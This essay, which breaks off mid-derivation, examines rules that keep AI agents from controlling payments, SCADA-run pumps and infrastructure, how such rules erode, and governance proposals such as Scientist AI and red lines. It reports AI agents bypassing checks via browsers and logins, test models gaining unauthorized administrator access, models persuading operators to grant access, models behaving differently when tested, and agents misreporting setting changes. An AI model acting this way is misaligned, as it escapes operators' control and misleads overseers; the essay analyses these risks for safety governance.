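# How rules that separate AI models from payments, machinery and infrastructure erode under commercial pressure

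## What separation rules are and where they act

A waterworks may let an AI model read its data but forbid it to change a pump setting. This is a capability separation rule, which denies or limits an AI model's power to act on a class of real systems, regardless of the model's abilities. The model may well calculate the right pump speed, perhaps more accurately than the operator on shift. The rule still applies, because the operator can ignore a bad suggestion but must deal with the effects of a bad pump setting. Similar rules keep models from moving money, placing trades or driving factory machines.

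One such rule comes with Nodeblue's *ignition-mcp-server*, a free program that connects AI models to Ignition. Ignition is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software, which operators use to watch and control a plant. The program lets a model read live "tags", the named values in the control system, such as the speed of a motor. It also has a tool that writes a new value to a tag and another that runs a script on the plant's Ignition server. Those two tools are off unless the person who starts the program adds the option `--enable-writes`. Nodeblue shipped the write tools in version 0.3 and added this restriction in version 0.5, so the rule became stricter over time.

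It is still only one command-line option, and how much protection it gives depends on everything else between the model and the motor.

### From text to a moving pump

A language model by itself produces text. It becomes an AI agent when someone gives it tools, which are functions it can call, and lets it take several steps towards a goal. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, an inbox or the course of a drone. The effector is the device or system that produces an action tool's real effect. It may be a motor or valve, a payment or trading system, or an infrastructure controller.

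A connector is software that links the model to another system. The main open standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In MCP, a "server" offers tools, and a "client" inside the application that runs the model sends requests to the server.

Suppose the waterworks' agent sends an instruction to run a pump at 1,800 revolutions per minute. Before the instruction reaches the motor, it passes through several enforcement points, which are places where somebody can apply a rule.

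A rule can first act at the model, which writes a short structured message naming the tool, the tag and the new value. The message has not yet changed anything in the world. At this stage, a rule is either trained into the model by the AI developer or written in the prompt by whoever builds the agent. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) presents a design for a water treatment agent in which the prompt lists the permissible actuators and the prohibited actions. The design also restricts the output format and evaluates each proposed strategy. A prompt is a poor place for the only copy of a rule because a model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a document.

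Next, the client receives the message and either forwards it or stops to ask the user. The company that makes the application controls this step, together with the user or administrator who chooses its permissions. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends ("SHOULD") that a human be able to deny tool calls, but requires ("MUST") access controls on the server.

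The server, or connector, then checks the request. This is where Nodeblue's lock acts, and the person who starts the program controls it. The maker of Ignition, Inductive Automation, has taken a different route with its own connector. According to Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access*, the module contains no tools at all: the plant's engineers write each one, choose which to expose and create the access key. (The sample configuration exposes every tool in a project with a single asterisk. The company calls this useful for testing.)

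To get any further, the connector needs a credential, the login or token that proves to the target system who is asking. Whoever owns the account or runs the authorization service can give the credential "scopes", which list what its holder may do. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate authorization server issues short-lived tokens, each valid for one MCP server. Nodeblue's quick-start example instead logs in to the plant as "admin", including for the read-only version.

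The target system and the effector come last. The Ignition server passes the new value down through the layers of the industrial network until a controller changes the motor's speed, and the plant's owner can set limits at this stage that apply to any sender. In payments, a card network often plays this role. A Stripe executive said on the company's blog that Mastercard or Visa verifies and authorizes an agent's token, as American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reports.

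The waterworks' rule looks weaker when the whole path to the control system is considered, because the missing command-line option blocks only the route through Nodeblue's own tools. Nodeblue's set-up instructions list four entry points on the Ignition server, for reading tags, writing tags, running scripts and fetching history. If the plant creates all four, its control system will accept a write from any program with the right login.

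### What an agent can do, and how freely

An agent's tools determine the set of actions open to it, which Stein calls its action space. Its settings determine its autonomy, meaning how far it proceeds without outside direction. For example, the coding agent Claude Code can stop for permission before it acts, or a user can start it with the same tools in a mode named "dangerously-skip-permissions". An agent with no tool for sending commands to a pump cannot change the pump in either mode, while an agent that has one needs at most a click of approval to do so.

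This would make rules easy to check if every tool did one thing. It is clear what a narrow tool allows, such as one that sends cryptocurrency through the exchange Coinbase. A general-purpose tool opens an unrestricted environment, such as a web browser, a whole computer or a code runner. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, but also through a browser with the user's login or a code runner with the right access tokens. Removing the Drive tool but leaving the browser therefore changes very little.

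Nodeblue's script tool is similar. A script on the Ignition server can do everything the tag-writing tool does and more, so locking one without the other would have been pointless. Such details matter more as action tools become more common. Stein estimates from download counts that they rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Four strengths of rule

The strictest rule allows no connection. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, covers operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. It favors designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and grants no persistent access back in. The model receives a copy of the data but has no path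 to the machinery for anyone to unlock later. The payments equivalent is a ban on linking bank accounts to a chatbot, which leaves the model able to discuss money only in general terms or from what the user types.

Read-only access lets a model connect to a live system but not change anything in it. ChatGPT's personal finance feature has this kind of access. When the feature launched in May, Quartz (2026) reported that it could connect to accounts at more than 12,000 institutions. OpenAI says it cannot move money, pay bills or make trades. CISA's infrastructure example is a predictive maintenance system that reads plant data and recommends when to take equipment down for repair.

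"Read-only" can also be just a label. MCP lets a connector mark a tool as read-only, and many applications use the mark to decide whether to ask for confirmation. The protocol's maintainers point out on their blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that an untrusted server can put this mark on a tool that deletes files. They argue that hard guarantees belong in network controls, sandboxes or the authorization layer. A rule is therefore truly read-only when the credential itself cannot write.

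Under a human-approval rule, the agent prepares an action and a person must approve it before it takes effect. In one checkout flow from the payments company Stripe, the agent opens an order with a seller and shows the buyer a card form. The buyer enters the card details and approves, Stripe returns a limited-scope payment token, and the seller charges it. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (Fasha, Al-Maayta and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent for Amman's water network with functions such as `close_valve()` and `adjust_pump_speed()`. An operator would have to approve the critical ones. So far, the project has demonstrated only the monitoring stage, on a simulated network.

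The loosest of the four lets the agent act alone within fixed limits. The token described in Stripe's *Shared payment tokens* has a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry date, and it stops working once a seller has charged the full amount. The agent's side sets these limits, which apply to what the *seller* can charge. They restrain the model only if the developer sets them where the model cannot change them.

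In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested firm limits on language model agents that changed settings on a working air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Every command went through one piece of code outside the model. The code checked whether the run allowed that setting, whether the value was in the permitted range and whether a person had recently intervened. It then applied limits on the size of each step, the change per hour, the total change and the waiting time between changes. The agents were given their goal but not told which setting they could use. Of the 61 commands that reached the check, it blocked 25: 15 named a setting the run didn't allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change and one was too large a step. The agents still brought the temperature or humidity into the target band in 12 of 14 runs.

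Limits of this sort block some actions but don't ensure that the permitted ones are sound. In *OperAItor* (2026), an agent system for chemical plants, the interface rejects out-of-range settings and gives the agent no way to change protection thresholds or bypass the plant's safety system. A command the interface accepts may still fail to fix the fault, or may trigger an emergency shutdown.

### How a rule fails

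Repeal is the most obvious way a rule fails. Someone with the authority to remove the rule decides to do it, as when the waterworks restarts Nodeblue's program with `--enable-writes`. There may be a record of who made the decision and when.

Circumvention leaves a rule formally in place but gives the agent the access that the rule forbids. At Joo and Kim's plant, operators can also change settings through a web page. The researchers' check held because the agents had no other way to change settings, but with a browser and an operator's login, the same agents could bypass it. Circumvention can also be unintentional. Joo and Kim discovered that an AI model they were using to grade answers had had access to their notes, and they ran its replacement in isolation.

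Much circumvention probably starts as integration creep, in which a model's access widens in small steps without anyone deciding to remove a rule. One engineer might add a browser so that the agent can look up manuals, and another might extend a credential for one urgent job. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that under the July 2026 version of MCP, clients should keep the scopes they have already requested when they ask for more, which is convenient for long tasks but means that permissions can accumulate.

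A rule can also stay in force while the activity it was meant to control moves outside its scope. Suppose the waterworks forbids any language model to write to its SCADA system, then buys pumps whose controllers have AI inside. CISA describes this trend among equipment vendors and adds that some of the devices may need an internet connection to function. The waterworks would pass an audit of its rule even though software that learned from data was adjusting its pumps. Likewise, a ban on bank transfers by AI models does not cover an agent that pays with a card token at a seller's checkout. These cases differ from circumvention because the old rule never forbade the new arrangement, though in practice the line between the two depends on how broadly the rule is worded.

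### Erosion or justified relaxation

Loosening a rule is sometimes right. If a waterworks has tested an agent hard for two years and it has done well, keeping every restriction can waste water or slow repairs. Loosening a rule is justified when there is first better evidence that the particular access it withheld is safe, and it counts as erosion when access widens without that evidence.

A guest column in Water Online (2026) promotes agents that notice a vibrating pump, order the part and adjust the flow setting. That convenience may be a good reason to want the separation rule removed, but it is not evidence of how often the agent would choose a harmful setting.

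Fasha and colleagues' plan for Amman contains both kinds of trigger. They require safety validation and regulatory approval before an agent takes any autonomous action on a live network. They also write that utilities can gradually enable direct control as they install motorised valves and automated pumps. Installing a motorised valve makes it possible for a model to close it, but is not evidence that the model should. A utility that switched on control when the valves arrived, without waiting for validation, would be eroding its rule, even though it might end up with the same system as a utility that relaxed the rule after validation.

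The evidence also has to be about the ability the model would need. In the Amman demonstration, ordinary code located a simulated leak of 30.1 litres per second and the language model only wrote the report, so a long run of good reports would be weak grounds for letting the model operate valves.

Success within limits does not justify removing them. Joo and Kim's agents had 12 good runs out of 14 with the check in place, and the check refused two in every five commands. Those refusals do not prove that the agents were dangerous, either. Eleven of them concerned the chilled-water setting, which the plant's own guidance advises operators to adjust together with the supply air. Replaying the refused commands in a simulator or on a spare plant would show what effect they would have had. If they turned out to be harmless, the plant would have a case for letting agents adjust the chilled-water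 setting within a range.

Even if an agent completed 14 independent runs without a harmful command, its true rate of harmful runs could be as high as 19% at the 95% confidence level. The result would also apply only to that model on that plant. Between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in a run by the open model GLM-5.2 lacked support in the evidence it had, compared with 4% to 19% for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, so a plant that swaps models needs new tests. Test results should come from the plant's logs, because in at least four of the 14 runs the agents' responses described changes to settings that had never happened.

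CISA and its partners recommend running such tests first on purpose-built test equipment, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then on the live plant. They also recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI. An outsider can check the logs to see whether the operator followed this order. If an agent was writing to live pumps before the tests were finished, the rule eroded, even if the results later turned out well.

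## Proposals to keep AI away from payments, machinery and infrastructure

When a waterworks locks its AI agent's write tools, the rule covers only that site. Researchers and campaigners have proposed rules for whole classes of models, and some governments have made commitments about nuclear weapons. Few of these proposals mention pumps or payments. Most would restrict a kind of AI, and readers have to work out which systems or equipment it would be barred from controlling.

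### AI that only answers questions

The oldest idea is to build an AI that can only answer questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system an oracle, and in 2012 he, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg examined ways of confining one. In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. Under both proposals, the developer keeps the model from acting by building nothing that carries out its answers. The drawback is that people have to take every action themselves.

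The main current proposal is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) presented in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents. They identify three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the range of actions open to the system). They claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such cases. Scientist AI would remove goals and leave very few affordances, since its only output is the probability that a statement is true, without limiting its intelligence. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, the nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, describe the aim as a highly intelligent system that cannot hold or pursue goals of its own.

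Scientist AI could also guard other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. A waterworks, for example, could let an ordinary agent run its pumps and use Scientist AI to screen the agent's commands. The proposal therefore still allows AI agents to control equipment under supervision, although Scientist AI itself would not.

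*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model would be trained so that it doesn't acquire goals. Software first labels most of the training text as "someone claimed X", and only direct measurements, proofs and executed computations as fact. The model then learns to estimate how likely statements are given this evidence, and nothing in training rewards it for what happens after someone uses an answer. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous model, because serious harm would take coordinated errors across many answers and training never pushes the model towards them.

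Separate code decides whether to release each answer. It compares the odds of harm if the system answers and if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is log 2 and the odds of harm from silence are 1 to 1,000, the code releases the answer only if the odds of harm from answering are at most 2 to 1,000.

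The proof in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explicitly excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, and larger agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. The paper also sets requirements for the labeling software but does not give a finished algorithm. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million and would need billions to train a frontier model.

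In that interview Bengio also said that LawZero's next step is an *agentic* Scientist AI, because "the world is demanding and building" agents. He expects the same kind of mathematics to give an agent the same guarantees, but the July 2026 proof covers only the predictor. If LawZero released the agent before extending the proof or testing the agent thoroughly, the best-known plan for AI without agency would itself be an example of erosion.

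### Limits on autonomy and computing power

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face base their rule in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) on how much control people give up. They rank systems by what the model decides. At the lowest level, a program prints the model's text. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths in the program, then which tool to run and with what inputs, then whether to keep going. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that developers should stop short of this level because a developer can control the code that lower-level agents use but cannot foresee what new code will do.

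This ban on full autonomy does not bar AI from any particular system. It would still allow an agent with a fixed payment tool, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. They wrote in February 2025 that technology companies had for this reason held back from agents that buy things on their own. Stripe's payment tokens now let agents do so within a spending limit. Mitchell and colleagues ask for agreed levels of autonomy, reliable override systems and ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits, but they name no regulator. They think little would be lost under the ban, since they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy.

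The proposal is inconsistent about what counts as full autonomy. Its main text defines it as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels doesn't mention constraints. By the table, any AI product that can write and run code is fully autonomous, including ChatGPT and Claude Code. By the main text, such a product is fully autonomous only if its code can get past the limits its developer set. So either AI companies have widely ignored the proposal, or it permits most of the agents they sell.

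*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) instead proposes stopping the development of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Governments would track the computing power used to train and to run AI, and set hard caps on each. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even without proof of negligence. The most capable systems would also need extensive safety guarantees before release. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through security features in AI chips, because only a handful of companies make the chips.

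The ban would be conditional. The campaign site *Keep the Future Human* says such systems "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". Society would forgo human-level general AI in the meantime, but Aguirre expects little loss. The *Keep the Future Human* essay predicts that tool AI would still be an enormous industry and provide almost everything people want. The caps remain a proposal and would need regular revision, since better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same computing power.

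Aguirre's plan also has no list of systems closed to AI. A narrow AI could run a power station's turbines if it met the safety requirements for its tier.

### Red lines around particular systems

A "red line" is a ban that holds in all circumstances. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on such bans, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. SpaceDaily reported more than 200 prominent signatories at the launch, and the campaign now counts over 300.

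The campaign endorses no specific ban, but its website gives examples of possible bans in areas such as nuclear command, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. None of the examples would bar AI from payments or industrial machinery, and the one about critical infrastructure concerns cyberattacks. To enforce bans, the campaign suggests a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an inspection body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its account of progress, written before the UN's July 2026 dialogue in Geneva, lists six workshops and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no new agreement between governments.

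The most direct separation rule came from a closed session in London in December 2025, where 76 experts discussed what the bans should be. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarizes the ideas that gathered notable support. One would deny advanced models direct access to critical infrastructure, large-scale financial services and the computers the models run on, so that "AI can recommend actions but can never execute them without human intervention". Another would strictly limit or prohibit autonomous control by *any* AI in fields such as finance, energy and water, where a single error could spread. A related idea would keep sensitive infrastructure disconnected from frontier models that have not passed rigorous security audits.

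The participants did not fully agree on these ideas, and they left "advanced" and "large-scale" undefined. They broadly favored working through public procurement, financing terms and sector regulation instead of waiting for a treaty. The main drawback they identified is that a country slow to adopt AI in its infrastructure may lose economically and socially, which could put governments off. The proposal also doesn't seem to be a high diplomatic priority. Control of infrastructure had its own heading in the London report, but it is not among the six risk areas that the campaign says came up at every workshop.

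Governments have gone furthest on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This rule applies to every AI model, regardless of capability. It is a political statement that each government enforces on itself, without inspections. Following it takes extra time in a crisis.

The campaign's website describes the agreed principle as covering launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions", which is broader than what the two presidents affirmed. Their statement does not rule out using AI for early warning and communications, and the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes a rush to integrate AI into those systems. A president could keep sole authority to launch while relying on a model to determine whether missiles were on their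 way.

### The argument for separation

The case for separation rests on an argument that none of the proposals sets out in quite this form:

1. Capable models make mistakes or pursue aims that nobody intended, and testing misses some of this.
2. A model needs an effector to do serious harm.
3. Withholding the effector therefore caps the harm.

The claim about testing is the best supported. Ordinary mistakes are enough to support it, even if a model has no hidden goals, and rare mistakes are hard to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one command in 10,000 is harmful, a waterworks would need about 30,000 independent test commands with no harmful ones. Even then, the result would hold only if the model behaved the same way in use as in tests, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models detected an evaluation and adjusted their behavior. It is much less certain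 how often capable models pursue unintended aims outside such experiments, but the argument holds if either kind of failure occurs.

The claim about effectors is true of machinery and money, because a valve does not turn until something acts on the model's output, but it is false of harm that text can do. Bengio and colleagues list bioweapon design and election propaganda among the ways to misuse their own goal-free system, and a rule separating models from payments and machinery would not prevent either.

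The weakness of these proposals is that a person can act on the model's output. Suppose a model gives harmful advice with probability *p* and its operator follows a fraction *a* of that advice. Separation then reduces the probability of harm from *p* to *p* × *a*. This cuts the risk by 90% if the operator follows a tenth of the harmful advice, but by only 5% if the operator follows 95% of it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a model confined to an isolated computer has some affordances, because it can influence the people who operate it. They add that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answer.

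A model with unintended aims makes this worse, since it could choose advice that looks right to the operator. Participants at The Future Society's session said that capable models might persuade people to obtain access or resources for them. In that case, operators would give little protection, because they mostly reject advice that looks wrong.

People who act on an AI model's output need a second source of information to check it against. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 US warning computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered that the alarm was false. The computers were already fully separated from the missiles, but this would have helped little if people had had only one warning system to consult. Likewise, a waterworks operator needs a pressure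 gauge that does not depend on the model.

Separation still limits speed, even when the operator trusts all of the model's output. An agent with a payment tool could send thousands of transfers before anyone looked at the account, whereas a clerk typing in each one might send a few dozen in an hour. Harm from bad advice therefore builds up more slowly, which gives someone else a chance to notice. The slower pace does not help with a single irreversible act, such as opening the wrong valve on a chemical tank.

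### The case against separation

Some of the benefits that separation gives up are themselves safety benefits. Mitchell and colleagues, who want limits on autonomy, mention robots that defuse bombs, remove poisons or work in hazardous factories. If a rule keeps AI out of such machines, a person may have to do the dangerous work. Aguirre's answer, that tools can provide nearly everything people want, is convincing where the product is knowledge, such as a diagnosis or a candidate drug. It is less convincing where the value comes from constant small adjustments. No building would pay an engineer to sit up all night approving each change that agents like Joo and Kim's make to an air-handling plant. (Aguirre's own plan would allow a narrow AI to do this job. A ban on all AI control would not.)

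Slow human action can also do more harm than a fast mistake. Take the simulated leak of 30.1 liters per second in the Amman project. If an operator needs an hour to approve closing a valve, the network loses about 108 cubic meters of water. Whether the agent should act at once depends on how much more often it would err than the operator. Acting at once is better on average if

extra chance of a wrong action × cost of a wrong action < loss per hour × hours of delay.

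Suppose water costs $1 per cubic meter and closing the wrong valve would do $100,000 of damage. Waiting an hour costs $108, so the agent should act alone only if its extra error rate is below about 0.1%. If the leak is flooding an electrical substation and doing $50,000 of damage an hour, the threshold rises to 50%. Fourteen runs without a harmful command still allow a rate of up to 19%. That would be sufficient evidence for the flood, provided the runs resembled the emergency, but far too little for the ordinary leak.

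That proviso weakens the emergency argument somewhat. Engineers can handle foreseeable emergencies with fixed devices, such as circuit breakers and relief valves, which act instantly without a language model. A capable agent could add most in an unforeseen emergency, but that is also where test results are least useful for predicting its behavior. Delay itself can also help, as it did in 1980. Still, a rule that forbids all AI action at an unstaffed site at night will sometimes lead to damage that even a mediocre agent would have prevented, and the rule's supporters should weigh that damage against its benefits.

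Another objection is that being able to intervene matters more than prohibiting access, because a ban protects people only while everyone obeys it, while an off-switch also works on an agent that gained access without approval. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a mandatory off-switch in all advanced AI systems. The switch would automatically halt a system that behaved dangerously, and only a person could restart it. For the most capable systems, the institute wanted a dead man's switch, which stops a machine unless someone keeps signaling that it may run.

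This objection is largely right for slow and reversible actions. If an agent sets an office to 26°C, someone will complain, and the building manager can switch the agent off and turn the temperature down. An off-switch is much less useful when the harm is done before anyone notices, as with a transfer that the bank cannot recall. Switching an agent off can also be dangerous. If it was running water pumps, something else has to keep up the pressure. In the same document, the Future of Life Institute also asked for a moratorium on AI that could escape human control, so it did not treat the switch as a substitute for prohibition.

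### Capability, autonomy or the system touched

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from an agent's capability and the environment it operates in. This distinction suggests a way to sort the proposals. Aguirre's caps depend mainly on capability, measured by computing power, although the liability rule also depends on autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues' rule depends on autonomy, as does Scientist AI, which restricts goals and actions but not intelligence. The nuclear commitment and the London proposal for finance, energy and water depend on the system that the AI touches. The London ban on direct access for *advanced* models depends on both the system and the model's capability.

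Suppose a city waterworks uses a small specialized model to set its pump speeds day and night. The model can issue only a fixed set of commands and cannot write code, and an operator can override it. The waterworks is also considering a much larger general model that would only advise the operator. Training that model took more computing power than Aguirre's cap would allow.

| What the rule depends on | Small model that runs the pumps | Large model that only advises |
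|---|---|---|
| Capability (Aguirre's caps) | Allowed | Forbidden, even as an adviser |
| Autonomy (Mitchell and colleagues) | Allowed while people keep some control | Allowed |
| System (London proposal for water, in its strict form) | Forbidden to act without a person | Allowed |

The three rules each give a different verdict on the small model, and the capability and system rules also give different verdicts on the other model. The verdicts also change for different reasons. For example, if an engineer gives the small model an unrestricted code runner to analyze its own logs, it becomes a fully autonomous agent, which Mitchell and colleagues would forbid, but the other two verdicts stay the same.

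## Why firms connect models despite the risk

An AI agent that runs pumps can save a water company money every day. A disaster may never happen, and if one does, other people will probably pay for most of the damage. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore connect the model when

*g* > *s* × *p* × *L*

where *g* is its yearly gain from connecting, *p* is the yearly chance of a serious failure, *L* is the total loss from such a failure, and *s* is the share of that loss the company bears. Society gains only when

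*g* > *p* × *L*.

In a hypothetical case, connecting a model is worth $2 million a year to a company but carries a 0.5% annual chance of a serious failure. The failure would cause a $1 billion loss, of which the company would bear 20%. The company's expected cost is therefore $1 million a year, so it connects the model and expects a net gain of $1 million a year. Society's expected cost is $5 million a year, $4 million of which falls on other people.

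A firm's share of the loss can be as low as 20% without any bad behavior, because a company worth $200 million cannot pay for more than $200 million of damage, whatever a court orders. Companies' risk disclosures are limited in a similar way. When the AI company Anthropic filed its share prospectus in October 2026, it had to tell investors what could hurt their investment, which covers *s* × *p* × *L* but not the rest of *p* × *L*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else.

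In the example, the company keeps the model separate once it bears more than 40% of the loss. At 50%, its expected cost from connecting is $2.5 million, so it connects only if staying separate would lose it more than $0.5 million of business to rivals that do connect. Society gains nothing when the company keeps that business, because the customers would only be moving from one company to another. If every rival also stayed separate, the company would lose no customers to them and would not have this reason to connect.

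The company also has to guess *p*, and it can learn very little about it from a clean record. If *p* is 0.5% a year, the company has a 95% chance of getting through ten years without a serious failure, and a manager who stays for four years has a 98% chance of leaving before one happens. Near misses are more informative. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had discovered to become an administrator and change system settings. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. These incidents don't give a value of *p* for a waterworks, but they are a good reason not to assume it is zero.

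### How small exceptions add up

In practice, a company gets a stream of small requests rather than making the single decision that the inequality describes, and integration creep can begin with any of them. Suppose one request for an exception arrives each month and each has a 5% chance of approval. By the 14th month, the company is more likely than not to have approved at least one, and the chance of reaching three years with no exceptions is 0.95^36, or about 16%.

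Suppose a strict manager receives one request a month for an exception and refuses 19 out of 20. If exceptions stay open until somebody remembers to close them, there is an 84% chance that the company has at least one by the end of the third year. Approving only one request in 40 lowers that chance to 60%. Expiry dates help more. If the manager still approves one in 20 but each exception lapses after three months, the chance that one is open at any given time is about 14%.

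This arithmetic assumes that the requests are independent. They usually aren't, since an engineer can ask again after a refusal and one approval sets a precedent for the next. A near miss, though, could make the manager stricter for a while.

A manager who judges requests one at a time can also miss the risk of combining them. A browser and a login may each be harmless if the agent lacks the other, so each adds almost nothing to *p* when the manager considers it alone. Together, they can give the agent control of the plant.

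### When people become the slow step

The gain from connecting a model also tends to grow as models improve, which is a main point of Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a response to Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI. Branwen argues that agents will beat tools because they are worth more economically and because they become more intelligent.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step in a process limits its overall speed more as the other steps get faster. In Branwen's example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions.

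The same thing can happen at a waterworks. Suppose an agent takes nine minutes to plan a change and an operator takes one minute to approve it. Dropping the approval saves 10% of the total time. If a new model makes the plan in 54 seconds and the operator still takes a minute, dropping the approval saves 53%. The company's *g* from removing the operator has grown without any new evidence about *p*.

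People can also become less reliable than the models they supervise. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which human players used chess programs as assistants. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and the programs checked for blunders. By around 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including misclicks. If operators reach that point, requiring their approval adds errors as well as delay. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so a program's success at it is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a burst water main.

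The intelligence argument is that a system learns and reasons better when it can choose what to do, such as which data to study, how long to think about a problem or which experiment to run. Branwen adds a proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can just answer the question when acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, which is a large assumption for rare emergencies.

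Only the economic argument is much of a threat to separation rules. A model can choose its own training data, search the web and run code on an isolated computer without ever touching a pump or a bank account. That would give it most of the intelligence Branwen describes. (Learning to control a particular plant is a partial exception, though a simulator can replace some of the practice.)

The economic argument assumes that buyers want results more than advice, that the person slows the process down and that competitors take advantage of delay. These assumptions fit trading well but are less plausible for a reservoir gate that moves twice a day, where saving a minute is worth almost nothing. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The essay also lists a dissenting work, Eric Drexler's *Reframing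 Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

### Drift without a decision

A company can also lose its safeguards without anyone weighing the gains against the risks. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, describes an organization's working habits as a point inside a space with three edges in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). The company goes bankrupt past one edge, the staff have more work than they can bear past another, and they are no longer working safely past the third. Staff constantly make small changes to how they work. Management pushes for lower costs, and staff look for easier ways to work. Both pressures move the point towards the safety edge.

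Several layers of protection can hide this movement. When somebody skips one safeguard, the others still work, so nothing visible happens. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. A transfer to a different port had changed the docking procedure, and managers were pressing the crew to hurry. These decisions were made by people in different departments and companies, none of whom could see how the decisions combined.

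The same could happen to an AI agent's safeguards. Suppose four independent checks stand between an agent and a pump, and each stops 90% of harmful commands, so only one in 10,000 gets through. An administrator then turns off the approval prompt because the connector already checks every command, and an engineer loosens the connector's limits, believing that an operator still approves every command. With two checks left, one harmful command in 100 gets through. If the agent issues 50 harmful commands a year, the expected number of accidents rises from 0.005 to 0.5 a year. But about six years in ten would still pass without an accident, and both decisions would seem sensible.

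Rasmussen's account requires that staff have some freedom in how they work, face steady pressure to save money or effort, and get weak feedback about how close they are to the limit of safe operation. The pressure does not strictly have to come from competition, since a city waterworks with no competitors still has tired staff and a budget to keep to.

His evidence comes largely from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. Organizations that noticed the drift and corrected it don't appear in such investigations, so the cases provide good evidence that drift can cause disasters but little evidence of how often it does.

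Rasmussen is skeptical of two common remedies. A wider safety margin may fail because people adapt and use it up, and safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He prefers to make the limit of safe operation visible to the people working near it. At the waterworks, a screen could show how many checks are still active before the engineer loosens another one.

### Racing against rivals

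*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team also picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

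A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward that rival. When *e* is 1, the team considers losing to the rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all start with the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* times the safety level. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra risk *ε* of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost, which gives

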